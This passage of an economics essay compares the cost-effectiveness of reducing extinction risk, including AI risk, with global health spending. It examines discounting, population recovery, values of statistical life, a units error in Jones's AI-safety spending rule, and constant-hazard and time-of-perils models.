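The smallest estimate, 10¹⁴ future lives, is Newberry's for a million years on Earth. With that horizon, bed nets are slightly more cost-effective than the pandemic programme and about 800 times more cost-effective than the remaining asteroid search. The larger estimates depend on space settlement or digital minds. A one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the Solar System is enough for Greaves and MacAskill to reach 10¹⁸ lives. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) gives an expected total of about 10³⁰. An average over such scenarios comes almost entirely from the largest one with any probability at all, so a very small and barely testable probability can determine whether asteroid detection is more cost-effective than bed nets.

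A constant extinction hazard or falling birth rates could also make the future much smaller than a million years at 10 billion people. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and at most 30 billion more people are ever born. If each lives 80 years, Matheny's system would cost about $15,000 per life-year instead of $2.50, with no discounting and no change in the risk.

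### Descendants on the disease side

These comparisons count the descendants of people who would die in an asteroid impact but not the descendants of a child who dies of malaria. The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that this difference needs a justification and rarely gets one. The usual assumption is that after any loss short of extinction, the population recovers to the level it would otherwise have reached. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) tests this assumption against three models of how many children people have.

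They compare events by a long-term value ratio, which is the percentage of all present and future lives lost divided by the percentage of present lives lost. For extinction, both percentages are 100, so the ratio is 1. A war that kills half the population also has a ratio of 1 if every later generation is half as large as it would have been.

| What determines family size | After deaths that leave land and machinery intact | Long-term value ratio |
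|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Survivors have as many children as before, so the gap is permanent | 1 |
| Natural resources (the Malthusian model) | Survivors are richer and have more children until the gap closes | Near 0 if the future is long |
| Income and the cost of parents' time (the Barro–Becker model) | Higher incomes favour more children, but higher wages make time for them more expensive | Below 1 if fewer than about 13% die, above 1 if more do |

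Only the Malthusian model guarantees recovery. In Alexandrie and Eden's version of the Barro–Becker model, the ratio is highest for a catastrophe that kills about 35 per cent of the population, though they warn against relying on the exact numbers. If a disaster destroys people and capital in equal proportion, wages and wealth per person do not change, and the Barro–Becker model then also predicts a permanent gap. Alexandrie adds in a later summary that the Malthusian model does too if natural resources disappear in the same proportion.

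In the earlier example, a disease kills a million people with 40 years left each, in a world of 8 billion people with a million years ahead of it. The break-even probability of extinction can vary enormously depending on what happens to the population after those deaths.

| Later population | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Recovers at once | 1 in 200 million |
| Recovers gradually, at a cost of 100 further life-years per death | 1 in 57 million |
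| 1% of the gap is permanent | 1 in 800,000 |
| The whole gap is permanent | 1 in 8,000 |

*Calculated without discounting.*

If the whole gap is permanent, extinction removes 8 billion people from every later generation and the disease removes a million, so the ratio is 8,000 to 1 however long humanity lasts. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, making the gap permanent moves the break-even probability only from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 8,000. Whether the population recovers therefore matters most to analysts who do not discount.

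A permanent gap is a strong assumption because it requires that no shortage of land or energy ever limits the population during those million years. Any such limit would eventually close the gap. The gap could also shrink if parents who lose a child have another. Malthusian limits hardly explain modern birth rates, which have fallen as people have become richer, but Alexandrie and Eden accept that these limits could return if high-fertility groups come to dominate or if AI drives growth until energy or land runs short. The advantage of preventing extinction is most secure if the limits return, and shrinks most if birth rates stay low and depend on social norms. Someone unsure which future to expect still has to account for the second case, since a 1 per cent chance of a fully permanent gap has the same effect on the expected burden as the third row of the table.

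Ordinary disease kills far less than 13 per cent of the population, so in the Barro–Becker model the population should recover somewhat. Alexandrie and Eden therefore imagine combining bed nets, at $5,000 per life saved, with $40,000 of new capital for the person saved, roughly the world average. That keeps the ratio of capital to workers constant and makes the gain in population permanent. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, $100 spent this way adds another 275 billion, over 1,000 times as many as Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic programme. This comparison does not depend on the number of future lives, which multiplies both figures. The bed nets and capital add more lives because they save a present life for $45,000, while the pandemic programme needs about $70 million. Alexandrie and Eden offer the calculation as an illustration, and it depends on the Barro–Becker model holding indefinitely.

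Unlike this calculation, their value ratio measures cost-effectiveness only if governments already spend so that the last dollar on each risk does equal good for present people. That is hard to believe, because the costs per death above range from thousands of dollars to more than a billion. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the 2025 version of their paper, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, also objects that money for pandemic preparedness reduces mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks together, so nobody can buy protection against only one of them.

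### Health-spending thresholds

Matheny, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, treats $100,000 per life-year as a price that rich countries already pay for health. The objection is that such thresholds reflect what people will pay to protect their own lives, or what other patients lose when a health service funds a new treatment. Neither measures how much a government should pay so that additional people will exist.

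In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent considers experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth. He calculates that counting a billion years of future generations multiplies the loss by 10 million, so the acceptable yearly risk would have to be far below 1 in 10²². But he asks who would be worse off for the loss of those generations, and suggests that policy should follow the majority's view on the question.

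A total utilitarian can reply that a good year of life is equally valuable whoever lives it. But the threshold would then justify paying up to $8 million for one additional birth, if the child would live 80 years, and no health service uses its threshold that way. The threshold also fails as a price for very large numbers of life-years. Matheny's system would remove a 1 in 2 million risk and save 8 billion expected life-years. At $100,000 each, those life-years would be worth $800 trillion, or about eight years of world output.

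Thorstad makes the more practical objection that someone trying to do the most good with a fixed sum should compare a project with the best alternative. He estimates that the best global health charities save a life-year for about $100. Matheny's estimate is below that figure, as are the undiscounted pandemic estimates based on the survey and the power law, but Newberry's $180 for extinction alone is above it. If only present lives count, all of the estimates exceed $100.

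## Two cost-benefit studies that count only people now alive

Governments already assign a monetary value to preventing a death, and using it requires no view about future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use this value to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. They reject Matheny's shortcut of counting every future life and then applying a threshold from ordinary health spending, because a government that did this would spend more than most of its citizens would accept. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the same value to ask how much of its income the United States should devote to making AI safe. He also finds that the benefits to people now alive justify spending very large sums, but his result depends on an error in the units.

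### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each pay $700 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them will die. Economists call the $7 million the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, and does not imply that anyone would accept certain death for that sum.

American agencies infer the figure mainly from wages, by measuring how much more employers pay for dangerous work. European agencies tend to ask people directly. For 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), since updated, gives $14.2 million for 2025. The figure has grown from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and real incomes have risen.

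### $400 billion over ten years

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an AI disaster, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant.

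Their programme would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list total about $320 billion. About $300 billion of that is for biosecurity, including a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Measures against nuclear war and work on AI safety get at most $10 billion each.

They judge that the programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the programme cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 expected lives saved. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

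Shulman and Thornley then assume the government pays the whole cost at once and gets the whole benefit ten years later. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the higher of the two rates in Circular A-4, the benefit shrinks to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

| Discount rate | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Benefit ÷ cost | Value of a 0.5-point cut | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.27 trillion | 3.2 | $6.4 trillion | 16 |
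| 3% | $945 billion | 2.4 | $4.7 trillion | 12 |
| 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 12.25% | $400 billion | 1.0 | $2.0 trillion | 5 |

*Calculated from Shulman and Thornley's inputs, at $7 million per life.*

The programme would fail the cost-benefit test only if the discount rate exceeded about 12 per cent. Lowering the rate from 7 per cent to zero only doubles the benefit, whereas replacing the 0.1-point cut in risk with 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, multiplies it by five. With that estimate, a 3 per cent rate and a value of $11.8 million per life, the benefit is about 20 times the cost.

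The assumption about timing is unfavourable to the programme. If the spending and the fall in risk were both spread evenly over the decade, discounting would reduce both by the same proportion, and the ratio would stay at about 3.2 at any discount rate.

Some of the Americans who would die in 2035 are not yet born. Shulman and Thornley calculate that people alive in 2025 would account for about 80 per cent of the American life-years lost. Counting only those life-years leaves a benefit of $517 billion at a 7 per cent discount rate. The programme still passes the cost-benefit test, as it would at any discount rate up to nearly 10 per cent.

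### Pricing years instead of lives

Discounting has so little effect here because it covers only the ten-year wait. The $7 million already includes the decades each victim would have lived after that, and the analyst does not discount them separately.

Shulman and Thornley also try putting a value on years of life, which gives a much less secure result. A catastrophe that killed every American in the mid-2030s would destroy about 14.6 billion American life-years, or 44 per person. At $100,000 per healthy year, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills five ninths of Americans by 0.1 percentage points is worth $412 billion, after discounting at 7 per cent for the time until the catastrophe. That is only just above the cost, and it counts all 44 years at full value, whereas health economists normally discount those years too. At 3 per cent throughout, each person loses about 24 discounted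 years, the benefit falls to about $330 billion, and the programme no longer covers its cost. The highest discount rate at which it does so drops from 12 per cent to a little over 2 per cent.

So the conclusion that the discount rate hardly matters depends on using a price per life. A good argument for that choice is that $100,000 per healthy year is a convention with no firm basis, while the value of a statistical life is at least based on what people do. But NICE and most other health agencies judge spending by its cost per healthy year, and for them the discount rate could determine whether reducing the risk is worth the cost.

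### Where the 0.1 points come from

The estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe matters most and has the least support. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that differ in everything we are uncertain about, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar. At a 7 per cent discount rate, the programme needs to succeed in only about 1 in 1,600 worlds to break even, but we cannot tell from past catastrophes whether it would.

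Spending in the bundle also doesn't match the sources of risk. AI accounts for more than half of Ord's risk estimate but about 3 per cent of the itemised cost, and monitoring wastewater does nothing to reduce AI risk. Taken alone, $10 billion for AI safety would have to cut the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000 to pass the cost-benefit test at a 7 per cent discount rate. The biosecurity items would have to cut it by much more because they cost 30 times as much.

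Shulman and Thornley make a better argument for those items in a footnote. One estimate of the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States is $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, a yearly risk of 1 per cent. Cutting that risk to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the $30 billion or so that the biosecurity measures would cost. The calculation doesn't rely on a forecast of an unprecedented event, and any protection against worse pandemics would be an additional benefit. To cover their cost, the measures would have to prevent nearly a fifth of ordinary severe pandemics, a claim that experience could eventually test.

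### What future generations would add

Shulman and Thornley also make the stronger claim that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to future people. (An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies.) They expect that the best measures would pass a cost-benefit test without that extra weight, and that the rest would reduce the risk only a little further.

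Part of their reasoning is that one precaution can reduce the benefit of another. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 per cent. If no other precaution is in place, a safer research programme that halves the first probability lowers the combined risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network has already halved the second probability, the same programme lowers the combined risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

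Refuges are the exception, because a bunker that keeps a few thousand people alive saves almost none of those living today. It therefore fails a cost-benefit test that counts only people now alive, however low the discount rate. Its value lies in the survivors' descendants. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges with the money citizens are willing to pay for the sake of their moral beliefs. At $5 per American per year, this would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think would be enough to build extensive refuges.

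The claim that the two policies would end up similar is plausible while governments spend so little that cheap precautions remain available. It is less plausible for a measure whose costs and benefits are nearly equal, because giving modest weight to later generations can get a rejected measure approved. Jones's model contains an example of this.

### Jones's spending rule

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats extinction by AI as a single risk that arrives on a known date. Until then people can spend part of their income on reducing it. They choose the amount that maximises

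u(c) + (1 − q(x))βV

with the following meanings:

- x is spending on safety per person, c is consumption, and the two add up to income, y.
- u(c) is the well-being that people get from consuming c, and u′(c) is the well-being from one more dollar.
- q(x) is the probability of extinction when spending is x. Jones writes it as δ, the symbol used above for pure time preference.
- V is the well-being in the rest of a person's life if extinction does not happen.
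- β is the weight that discounting leaves on V. Jones uses 1 per cent a year, so β is 0.90 for a date ten years away.

Spending should rise until the last dollar costs as much well-being as it gains:

u′(c) = −q′(x)βV

The left side is the loss from consuming a dollar less. On the right, −q′(x) is the fall in risk that the dollar buys. Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c)c, and writing s for the share of income spent on safety gives

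s/(1 − s) = ε × q(x) × βV/(u′(c)c)

Here ε is the percentage fall in risk from a 1 per cent rise in spending. The last factor is the value of a person's remaining life divided by yearly consumption, which is about 180 with $10 million per life and consumption of $56,000. Jones cautiously guesses 0.01 for ε and 1 per cent for the risk, and gets 1.8 per cent of GDP.

For more exact answers he needs a formula for how spending affects risk:

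q(x) = (1 − φ)q₀ + φq₀e^(−ax)

Jones sets q₀, the risk with no spending, at 1 per cent, and φ, the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, at one half. The constant a measures how quickly spending reduces the risk and equals −t ln(1 − ξ), where t is the number of years until the risk arrives and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, also set at one half. Spending a full year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

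Jones also sets the η of the Ramsey formula at 2 (he calls it θ). With income per person set to 1, the rule becomes

e^(ax) = aφq₀W(1 − x)²

where W is the discounted value of remaining life in years of consumption. Jones ages his typical American, who is 40 and has 40 years left, to 50 by the time the risk arrives. That reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million and makes W about 122. Both sides of the equation then equal 3.0 when x is 0.158, so the model recommends spending 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years.

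Optimal annual spending is 16.9 per cent if the danger is 5 years away. It falls to 10.2 per cent at 20 years, because the spending can be spread over more years and the people at risk will have fewer years left to lose. Jones also tries counting one future generation, equal in number to people now alive, with each life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. That raises the baseline to 29.5 per cent.

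Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Allowing a risk of up to 10 per cent raised the average to 20.7 per cent, slightly more than the 18.4 per cent he got from counting the extra generation.

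### Why the 1 per cent rate matters little

The discount rate in this model, as in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, applies only to the wait. Without discounting, the baseline rises from 15.8 to 16.9 per cent of GDP. It falls to 13.6 per cent of GDP with a discount rate of 3 per cent, and to about 9 per cent with a rate of 7 per cent.

The $10 million already reflects people's impatience about their own later years. Someone with 40 years left who values them at $10 million might weigh each year equally, at $250,000. Or they might discount at 3 per cent, so a year now is worth about $430,000 to them and later years are worth less. Wage data show only the total, so if economists revised their view of how impatient people are, they would revise the value of each year but not the $10 million.

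This is convenient for valuing present lives, but it means that Jones accepts whatever impatience workers show when they choose jobs. That impatience does not show how much weight people born later should get, and Jones does not use it for that purpose. He chooses how many future people to include.

### Ten years of spending for the price of one

The published percentages result from a units error. The recommended spending, 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, costs 1.58 years of GDP in total. But Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP, and the spending would remove two thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP.

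A simpler calculation shows the same problem. In slides from August 2025, Jones repeats that spending a year's GDP cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person.

The error comes from the constant a, which contains t. As a result, the formula includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but subtracts only one year's lost consumption. To subtract the lost consumption for every year, the right-hand side of the rule must be divided by t. In the baseline, the right-hand side then becomes 0.42(1 − x)², while the left-hand side is never below 1, so the first dollar returns about 42 cents and no amount of spending is worthwhile.

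| Case | Jones's formula | With every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk, 10 years away | 15.8% | 0 |
| 5 years away | 16.9% | 0 |
| 20 years away | 10.2% | 0 |
| One future generation counted | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |

*Share of GDP to spend each year. The last column and the last two rows are calculated from Jones's formula and inputs.*

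The correction would also make zero the answer in more than three quarters of his random runs, instead of a third.

Jones's general conclusion can still hold after this correction if the risk is higher or the spending more effective. In the corrected baseline, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4 per cent. This threshold is 2.1 per cent with no discounting and rises only to 4.4 per cent at a discount rate of 7 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk were 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. On those figures he is right to recommend large sums, although an earlier survey, cited by Shulman and Thornley, included permanent disempowerment in its question, and people might live through that.

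Jones has kept to the original result. He told Gilson (2026) that the country should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, more than $310 billion a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls a third of that "easy to justify", but it is not easy to justify with a 1 per cent risk and his own assumption about how much spending reduces that risk.

That assumption may well be too pessimistic for small budgets. Jones derives the effect of the first dollar from a guess about the effect of spending an entire year's GDP, and safety work probably includes some cheap opportunities that a smooth curve doesn't capture. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year. If the first few billion dollars reduced risk by ten times as much as the curve implies, they would easily pass a cost-benefit test at a 1 per cent risk, but the case for spending 8 or 15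 per cent of GDP would be no stronger.

A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so more than a thousandfold) raises the worse possibility that spending $100 billion a year would do harm. The commenter's reason is that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of having increased it. The model cannot represent such harm because q(x) only falls as spending rises.

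### Does the price fit extinction?

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) accepts that society should invest much more in reducing the risk, but doubts that the value of a statistical life measures how much society is willing to pay. That value is estimated from choices such as buying safer cars, where the people who pay are mostly the people who benefit. Staying at home during the pandemic, which Jones uses as a precedent, also protected those who did it. An American programme that prevents extinction would protect everyone, including the citizens of countries that paid nothing. Those countries therefore have a reason to let the United States pay, and might take more risks with AI.

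She tests the point on asteroids. She roughly estimates that the United States spent $3 billion, a generous figure, and cut the ten-year chance of an impact wiping out its population by 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that is about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. In a 2023 survey, 60 per cent of Americans called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA, so indifference does not explain the low spending.

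Chevalier's arithmetic is sounder than her inference that the government values a life at only $0.75 million. The inference assumes that further spending would have saved more lives at the same price, but $3 billion may largely complete the work of deflecting asteroids. In that case, the low cost per life shows only that the government got a bargain. She is right, though, that no government has yet spent on any extinction risk as Jones's model implies it should.

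Shulman and Thornley see the benefit to foreigners as an opportunity for countries to share costs. On their cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Both studies also leave out any years of life that AI might add by curing disease. Losing some of those years would count against a safety measure that delayed AI.

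### Passing a test and outranking an alternative

A programme passes a cost-benefit test if its benefits exceed its costs. Many programmes pass when each life saved is valued at $7 million to $12 million. The test compares the programme with what citizens would otherwise have bought for themselves, and does not show whether the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

Shulman and Thornley's programme costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, which compares well with many transport and environmental regulations. If people in all countries are counted, cutting the chance that 5 billion people die by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. The figure in the forum discussion of Jones's paper is about $5,000 per life for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries.

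| Programme | Price of a 0.1-point cut in risk | Cost per American life | Cost per life worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | $10 trillion | $29 million | $1.2 million |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.1 points | $400 billion | $2.2 million | $80,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.5 points | $80 billion | $440,000 | $16,000 |
| GiveWell's recommended charities | – | – | $5,000 |

*Undiscounted. Jones's row assumes that 340 million Americans and 8 billion people worldwide would die, and a GDP of $31 trillion.*

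To match $5,000 per life, the $400 billion programme would have to cut the decade's risk, which Shulman and Thornley estimate at 1.85%, by 1.6 percentage points. Comparing life-years instead of lives would widen the gap, because malaria nets mostly save children. Health charities could not spend $400 billion at anything near their present cost per life, so the comparison holds only for smaller sums.

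The forum comment divides Jones's $10 million by $5,000 to get a ratio of 2,000 to 1. This is a common mistake, because $10 million is the most that an American government should pay to save a life, while $5,000 is what a charity actually pays. A catastrophe programme might save lives for far less than $10 million each.

A reader's comment on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* assumes a 1 in 10 chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of safety research would lower that chance by a hundredth of itself, or 0.1 percentage points. On those assumptions, the research would save lives at $125 each. The same reduction costs 400 times as much in Shulman and Thornley's cautious version and about 10,000 times as much in Jones's baseline. When only people now alive are counted, switching between official discount rates changes the result far less than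 these differences in cost.

An American cost-benefit test counts only American lives, so it could not produce this ranking even with perfect estimates of risk. Malaria nets would fail the test because they save almost no American lives, even though they save a life for $5,000. If the government valued every life in the world at $7 million, the catastrophe programme's benefits would be nearly 90 times its cost before discounting, and the nets' benefits would be 1,400 times their cost.

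## When the policy changes the hazard: constant-risk models and the time of perils

A discount rate that includes an extinction hazard treats that hazard as fixed, but a programme to prevent extinction aims to lower it. The hazard then affects the programme's value through both the amount of risk there is to remove and the number of further years people can expect if they survive.

Holding the discount rate fixed when a policy lowers the risk of extinction can cause a large error. If a treaty permanently lowers the yearly risk from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, humanity's expected future grows from 500 to 1,000 years, a gain of 500 years. An analyst who credits the treaty with removing 0.1 percentage points of risk every year, but still discounts at 0.2 per cent, finds a gain of only 250 years. If the treaty instead lowered the risk to 0.02 per cent, the true gain would be 4,500 years, but the same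 method would give only 450.

### Cutting the risk for a year, for ever or for a century

With a constant population N, a constant annual extinction hazard h, no pure time preference and no time horizon, expected future life-years are N/h. A programme that lowers this year's probability of extinction by ε, and has no later effect, therefore saves εN/h expected life-years. For 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million reduction saves 8 million expected life-years if h is 0.1 per cent and 80 million if h is 0.01 per cent. The same reduction is worth more in a safer world because humanity can expect to last longer if it survives this year.

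If a programme instead removes a fraction f of the hazard in every future year, it saves

f/(1 − f) × N/h

Halving the hazard doubles the number of years humanity can expect to survive, and cutting it by nine tenths multiplies that number by ten. The gain in years is smaller when the initial hazard is higher. Halving an annual hazard of 0.2 per cent adds 500 expected years, compared with 50 for a hazard of 2 per cent.

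A cut that lasts for one century has a more surprising value. Let r be the chance of extinction in each century and v the value of a century of human life, which people receive only if they reach the century's end. Let W be the expected value of the whole future. People who survive this century gain v and then face the same prospects again, so

W = (1 − r)(v + W)

which gives W = v(1 − r)/r. Surviving the century is worth v + W, or v/r. A programme that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by fr, so its value is

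fr × v/r = fv

In the constant-risk model, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on the initial level of risk. Halving it is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. Even eliminating it is worth only one century, because the programme adds one safe century, followed by the same prospects humanity would have had without it.

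Toby Ord set out this reasoning in an unpublished note. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018, cited by later authors under the name Adamczewski) developed it into a fuller model, and David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* extended it. Ord works with fractions because a percentage point becomes harder to remove when few are left. Reducing the risk gains little when it is high, because there is little future to save, or when it is low, because there is little risk to remove. In a passage that Sittler quotes, Ord adds that "there is no sweet spot between these extremes".

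Half a century of life for 8 billion people is 400 billion life-years, about 140 times the burden of all disease and injury in 2023. But a programme may secure only a small share of that. In Thorstad's example, an action that removes a trillionth of the risk would be worth a trillionth of a century, or less than one life-year in total across the world's population.

The result also casts doubt on the very low costs per life-year in the asteroid and pandemic estimates. Matheny's asteroid system costs $4 million per expected death prevented, which he divides by a future of 1.6 million years to get $2.50 per life-year. Ord puts this century's existential risk at one in six. If the same risk recurred every century and all of it were extinction, the expected future would be about 550 years, and the system would cost about $7,300 per life-year.

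The result does not depend on using centuries as the time step. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, rebuilds the model with yearly steps so that it can represent policies such as a limit on computing power for AI that a new government repeals after five years. Under a constant hazard, halving the risk for five years is worth about two and a half years of human life. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, halving it for a thousand years is worth about 390 years, and halving it for ever is worth 1,000. How long a programme's effect lasts can therefore matter more than how much risk it removes at the start.

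### Growth does not rescue the pessimist

Many people who want to spend heavily on preventing extinction also think extinction is likely, but Thorstad argues that these two positions are in tension. He tests whether the value of prevention becomes enormous again if later centuries are worth more than this one, perhaps because more people will be alive.

| Value of later centuries | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
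|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rises in proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Rises with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Rises with the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

*Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, as a multiple of the value of the present century. The growth rows are Thorstad's results.*

Growth raises every figure, but far more when risk is low than when it is high. The last row could describe a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a fixed speed. Its value at a 20 per cent risk per century is about a millionth of its value at 0.2 per cent, because at the higher risk it would rarely last long enough to spread. Thorstad also doubts that such growth will start soon, and a delay would reduce the figures further.

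Lowering the risk in several centuries does not add much value either. Eliminating all risk for the next N centuries adds only N centuries of value. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18 per cent, is worth five ninths of the value of the present century.

### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, go further, arguing that a greater risk of extinction weakens the motive to prevent it. In their model, humanity dies out in each period with probability M, and if it survives, each person dies with probability m, whatever their age. People have no pure time preference and discount later consumption only because they, or everyone, may be dead by then.

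The weight that remains after one period of delay is the discount factor. It depends on whose well-being counts:

| Whose well-being counts | Discount factor | With a constant population |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | (1 − M)(1 − m) | (1 − M)(1 − m) |
| A dynasty | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M |
| A genetic line | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α | (1 − M)(1 − m)^(1 − α) |
| Society, in the long run | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 1 − M |

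*From Growiec and Prettner. The birth rate is b. The number α, between 0 and 1, allows for the fact that a child carries only half of a parent's genes.*

A selfish person has no reason to distinguish between the risk of individual death (m) and the risk of extinction (M), since either would end their life. A dynasty can replace members who die, so if births balance deaths, m drops out of its discount rate. M remains because having more children does not protect a dynasty against extinction.

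Suppose m is 1.25 per cent a year, which gives an average life of 80 years, and M rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The selfish person's expected future falls from 74 years to 69, and the dynasty's from 1,000 years to 500. Growiec and Prettner conclude that bad news about humanity's survival should make people at least as impatient as equally bad news about their own. They expect this impatience to discourage long-term investment, including investment in preventing extinction, which would leave the risk high.

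The paradox arises when they apply these discount factors to prevention. Their equations describe how people weigh consumption at different dates, and do not include a programme that changes M. In the discussion that follows, they treat prevention like any other investment with a distant return, as if its benefit were a fixed amount that a higher M could only shrink. But a higher M also means there is more risk to remove. In the one-century case, the two effects cancel exactly, so the motive for prevention stays the same.

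A higher risk weakens the motive to reduce it if people expect the extra danger to be permanent and the programme removes a fixed number of percentage points, but strengthens the motive if the danger is temporary. When later centuries are safe, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk this century saves twice as many expected years as removing a tenth of a 10 per cent risk. Waiting for results also reduces the expected benefit, though usually only modestly. If research takes 30 years to produce results, the chance that people will still be around to use them is 97 per cent at a yearly hazard of 0.1 per cent and 74 per cent at 1 per cent.

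Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believed that an intervention would lower the risk, they could approve it and reduce their estimate of M at the same time. This exception covers every programme that a cost-benefit study would recommend, because anyone who values a programme for its expected reduction in risk already believes that it will lower the risk.

The argument might still explain why people who think nothing can be done save and plan less, but the effect would be small at ordinary levels of impatience. Growiec and Prettner report that economic models typically use discount rates of about 5 per cent a year, and that experiments on individuals find an average of 33 per cent. Doubling an extinction hazard of 0.1 per cent would raise the 5 per cent rate only to 5.1 per cent. Disbelief in the danger, which they also discuss, seems a better explanation for low spending.

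Their earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), adds a constant hazard from asteroids, nuclear war and other background causes to the discount rate, and models the danger from advanced AI separately. It acknowledges that AI might also raise or lower the background hazard, in which case a fixed addition to the rate would no longer be correct.

### A time of perils

The results so far that limit the value of prevention all assume that the danger never passes. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. Those that survive this period may last a very long time.

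Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year for the next century and one in a million a year afterwards. Humanity can expect to survive for 95 years of the century, and has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the safe period, which lasts a million years on average. The total expected survival time is about 900,000 years, compared with 1,000 if the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent.

| Yearly hazard after the first century | Expected years | The same, with δ of 1% | Gain from removing a tenth of the first century's risk |
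|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91 | 10 years |
| 0.01% | 9,100 | 94 | 96 years |
| 0.001% | 91,000 | 94 | 950 years |
| 0.0001% | 905,000 | 94 | 9,500 years |

*Calculated for a constant population. The last column has no pure time preference.*

Two people can agree on the forecast of a time of perils and still disagree about the value of getting through it. The forecast matters a great deal to someone with no pure time preference but hardly at all to someone with a δ of 1 per cent, who gives so little weight to the years after 2126 that making them a thousand times safer raises the total by only 3 per cent.

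The dangerous period also has to be short. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20 per cent per century until the danger passes.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
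| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

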